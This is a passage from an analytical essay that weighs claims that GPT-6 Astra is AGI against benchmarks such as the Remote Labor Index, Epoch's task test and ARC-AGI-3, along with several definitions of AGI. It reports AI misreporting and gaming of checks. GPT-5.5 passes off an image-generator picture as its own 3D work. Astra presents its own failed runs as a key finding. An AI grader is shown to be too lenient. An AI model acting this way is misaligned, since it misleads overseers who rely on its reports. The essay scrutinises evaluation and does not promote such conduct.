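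Scores on it have risen fast. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 15.8 per cent in July 2026. By 10 November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent, according to *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), a report on the latest rankings by the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8. The Center for AI Safety says the best score is doubling every three months, which fits the rise so far, since four doublings take 2.5 per cent to 40. At that pace a model would finish more than half of the projects within about a month of the November ranking, although a percentage can't keep doubling for long.

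Even a score above 50 per cent wouldn't settle the matter, because the Charter refers to the value of work and the RLI counts projects equally. The 240 projects cost $143,991 in all, but half of them cost $200 or less. Fable 5.2's score of 41.3 per cent represents about 99 projects. Those would be worth less than $20,000, or under 14 per cent of the total, if they were the 99 cheapest, and at least two-thirds of the total if they were the 99 most expensive. The actual share is probably nearer the middle, since the Center for AI Safety found in July that models were no worse at projects that had taken people longer.

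The RLI also covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, and it excludes physical labour, direct contact with clients and anything that takes months to evaluate. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that jobs Americans could do entirely from home accounted for 46 per cent of wages. An AI that outperformed people at all of those jobs and nothing else would therefore fall just short of "most economically valuable work". Counting the paperwork in other jobs, such as nursing and building, might take the desk-based share past half. But even if Astra could do 20.8 per cent of all home-based work, which is a generous assumption, that would be about 10 per cent of wages.

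The index also gives a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's results for its research intern. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human graders with an AI agent, which it tuned until its overall verdicts on four older models matched theirs. On newer models, the AI grader passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's when people had passed 6.25 per cent, and 18.8 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's when people had passed 8.33 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator rather than from its own crude 3D model, which a grader could discover only by opening the 3D file. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether its agents had succeeded at research tasks. Those tasks may be easier to grade than 3D design work, but if the classifier also passes too much of newer models' work, some of the improvement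 that OpenAI measured between January and July came from the grading.

### Epoch's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, ran a test closer to a research intern's job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks that the institute's staff do regularly, such as designing charts and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first, meeting 65 per cent of the criteria. Epoch would hand a task over to AI only if the work met all of them. It would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

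In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was studying so little room to answer that 22 per cent of runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A human intern could easily make the first mistake, but the second is worse because a supervisor who read only the summary would be misled, and an automated grader might well count the task as a success.

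Others had a better experience. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Pachocki considered Astra the automated research intern he had wanted, three days before OpenAI published its measurements. After heavy use, Latent.Space's testers described Astra as one of a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". Both accounts could be accurate, because Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at tasks that depend on judgment, and Latent.Space mostly gave Astra engineering work.

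Epoch's method is biased in the other direction. The researchers removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates it. Removing such tasks helps Epoch see what AI can't do yet. But if Epoch removes every task once a model can do it, no model will ever appear to do most of Epoch's work, even if AI is doing nearly all of it by then.

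By early December, GPT-6.2 Astra had replaced the earlier Astra as OpenAI's newest model. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged the newer model more intelligent but less useful in many ways. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the Epoch test with those two models and four others, and none met the standard for an employee.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

The answer changes with the definition, even though the model and the evidence stay the same.

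| Definition | Evidence on Astra | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Charter, 2018 | Finishes 20.8% of paid remote projects to a client's standard | No |
| OpenAI, 2023: generally smarter than humans | Beats the average person at unfamiliar puzzles; falls short of Epoch's staff at their own jobs | Arguable |
| Microsoft profit test, 2023 | OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion in one quarter | Not on present profits |
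| Five-level scale, short wording | Operates a computer and has helped with new mathematics | Level 4, but no level is called AGI |
| Five-level scale, longer wording | OpenAI's agents needed help in most successful tasks of four to eight hours | Probably Level 2, and again no level is called AGI |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | Can discuss and attempt an open-ended range of things | Yes, and so were earlier chatbots |

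The verdict on the Charter is the firmest. It would be wrong only if the RLI and Epoch's tasks were both badly unrepresentative of paid work and Astra were far better at the remaining work, much of which involves lifting, driving or talking to people.

Whether an AI system meets the 2023 definition depends on which humans it is compared with. Musser (2026) reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself. Goertzel thought it lacked a creative spark. But he has a doctorate in mathematics and has worked on AI for decades. If Astra equals him across a wide range of subjects, it is smarter than most people in the ordinary sense of the word.

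The profit test would require a forecast. OpenAI's quarterly revenue from all its products was $6.7 billion. Even if it could keep half of that as profit, which is optimistic for a company losing twice as much as it earns, it would need $200 billion of sales to make the $100 billion. That would take about seven and a half years at the same rate of revenue, whereas Astra had a successor in about three months. Someone who expected sales to keep multiplying could still argue that OpenAI's systems had "the ability" to make the money, and the reported wording doesn't rule that out.

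The best evidence for Level 4 on the five-level scale is in number theory. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 246. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced the figure to 240, and OpenAI says that Astra "helped establish" a bound of 186. That easily satisfies the short description of Level 4, "can aid in invention". Whether it meets Altman's fuller description, of something like a scientist, is harder to judge, and the word "helped" leaves unclear how much of the work people did. OpenAI has published the proof and an abridged record of the model's reasoning, so mathematicians can check the result.

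In Musser's article, Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, says a truly intelligent system would learn better than people after reading far less than they do. Astra fails this standard, which doesn't depend on jobs or test scores, because it learned from an enormous amount of text. ARC Prize comes close to this view when it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

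### One test, several scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports twelve scores for Astra, from 17.5 to 99.9 per cent, depending on how long the model reasoned before answering and which harness ran it. The scores vary this much even though every model plays the same kind of game and a computer counts its moves, which seems to avoid arguments over definitions.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness using OpenAI's context management |
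|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's context management and no extended reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did on the standard harness with the most reasoning effort. So how the software managed the model's memory mattered more than how much reasoning the model did. The 99.9 per cent score was the best of six attempts, but even the lowest was 96.7 per cent.

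OpenAI had argued for its settings five weeks before Astra came out. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders object that the official harness erased a model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When they let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. ChatGPT already uses both settings.

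A harness that discards the model's earlier reasoning doesn't allow a fair comparison with a person, who remembers what she was thinking a moment ago. But ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's system retains, and a model on the standard harness can still carry forward any notes it writes. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness. It now publishes scores for both setups.

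Many readers saw a comparison that is wrong on either view. It put Astra's 99.9 per cent next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web admits that it printed the two figures without a caveat. The fair comparison is 62.7 per cent for Astra against 7.8 per cent for Sol, which is still an eightfold improvement.

Nvidia's result shows how much a harness can improve a model's performance. Nvidia took Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2 per cent, and added a memory that survives when the model's context fills up and a supervisor program that redirects it when it goes round in circles. Without any change to the model itself, the system cleared every level of the public demonstration games, which anyone can play in advance. 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, quotes François Chollet's objection that 100 per cent on those games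 isn't 100 per cent on the benchmark, which uses games that developers haven't seen.

The human side of the comparison is also hard to interpret. ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, but the average person would not score 100, because the score measures how few moves a player needs. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who finished it, so about half of those who finish need more, and others never finish. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records of human play that the average tester would score 48 per cent. If that estimate also holds for the unpublished games, Astra beat the average tester on both harnesses, and the choice of harness affects only the margin. ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public without selecting for skill at puzzles, and keen gamers would have set a harder baseline.

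### Definitions, questions and judges from outside OpenAI

One remedy is for people outside the AI companies to write the definition. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, did this in 2025 with a large group of researchers in *A Definition of AGI*. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure it, they used a psychological theory of human intelligence to identify ten broad abilities, such as reading and writing, mathematics and long-term memory, and weighted them equally. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 a little under 60.

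This definition is far more precise than anything OpenAI has published about AGI, and OpenAI couldn't alter it to suit a product launch. But a system that was perfect at nine of the ten abilities and couldn't store any new memories would score 90 per cent, despite having the fault for which Altman refused to call GPT-5 AGI. The equal weights are also just a convention. And because the definition measures mental abilities, a high score wouldn't show that a system outperforms people at paid work, which the Charter requires.

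Forecasting websites have had to be even more exact, because their users compete for accuracy and will argue over every word. Metaculus, one of the best known, has a question about when "weakly general" AI will arrive. It requires a single system that can do the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal in a contest called the Loebner Prize
- score at least 90 per cent on a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to
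- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers
- explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

An outsider could show that a claim made on these terms is false, and Metaculus settles disputes. But parts of the rules are outdated. They refer to the Loebner Prize, which was last held in 2019. Modern language models also learn from so much of the internet that they have surely seen more than ten SAT papers, so a model that can prove new theorems about primes might fail the question because of its limit on SAT papers. A stricter Metaculus question about general AI requires the system to assemble a complicated model car, which Astra can't do because it has no hands. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether one thinks AGI includes physical work.

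A question could instead resolve "yes" if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI. But that question would have been hard to settle on the evening of 3 September 2026, because Brockman had said he personally thought OpenAI had achieved AGI but had avoided formally declaring it. The question's writer would have needed to anticipate this and require a formal declaration.

Outside judges are the third option. Without ARC Prize, the public would have had only OpenAI's own figure of 99.9 per cent. Figures that companies publish about themselves can also change. Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five results had changed after publication, according to The Next Web. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 per cent to 2 and back to 4.2. The post's FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8 per cent to 78, then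 rose to 83. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy called this "benchmaxxing", meaning re-running tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thought last-minute changes were normal but wanted companies to explain them. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic, which makes deliberate manipulation less likely.

Outside evaluators can also benefit from particular results. The Center for AI Safety warns about the dangers of AI, and fast-rising scores support the warning. ARC Prize gains attention when a famous model does well on its test. OpenAI's launch post quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", but omits ARC Prize's statement that it wasn't claiming Astra was AGI. A panel chosen jointly by several companies and their critics would be harder to quote selectively.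 The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in October 2025 might have been a start if they had named its members.

### When it is fair to change a definition

The best objection to all this is that OpenAI was right to change its definition. In 2018 nobody knew that AI would prove theorems before it could reliably lay out a chart. It would be stubborn rather than honest for a company to keep describing progress in its old wording after learning this. Metaculus has kept its original criteria for "weakly general" AI, so forecasters may one day have to argue about a defunct contest and a 1984 video game to decide whether AI has met them.

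I think the objection is right about definitions in general but doesn't excuse OpenAI. Scientists often revise definitions, and they do it in a way that keeps old results usable. In 1983 metrologists redefined the metre as the distance light travels in a certain fraction of a second. They chose the fraction to make the new metre match the old one as closely as anyone could measure, so existing rulers could still be used.

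AI testers do something similar when they number the versions of their tests. OpenAI's launch tables give Astra 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis's index, and Artificial Analysis gives it 53 on version 4.3.2. The second score is lower because Artificial Analysis made the tests harder, and readers can tell from the version numbers that the two scores aren't comparable. ARC Prize has likewise replaced its test twice as models improved, and it still publishes the older tests' results under those tests' names.

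OpenAI has never labelled its definitions of AGI in this way, so readers can't easily tell whether a new claim reflects a better model or a looser definition. It could have graded the same system under both the old and new wording. In September 2026, for example, it could have written that its agents met the definition of a research intern under human direction, and then said separately whether they met the standard that Pachocki announced in October 2025. Readers could then have seen how much the claim depended on the new wording. A company that changes a definition a year before a result has probably learned something. If it announces the change and the result together, outsiders can't tell whether it learned something or changed the definition for convenience.

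In December 2026, Altman still had a few weeks to make his end-of-year forecast checkable. He could have said that by 31 December OpenAI would have a system that finishes more than half of the RLI's projects to a client's standard, according to Scale AI's graders. That would have been a bold forecast, since Astra scored 20.8 per cent in November. He might have objected that drawing logos for freelance clients isn't what he means by AGI, since in August he cared most about the ability to invent new things. Then he could have asked a group of mathematicians to list twenty unsolved problems and predicted how many the system would solve without human help.
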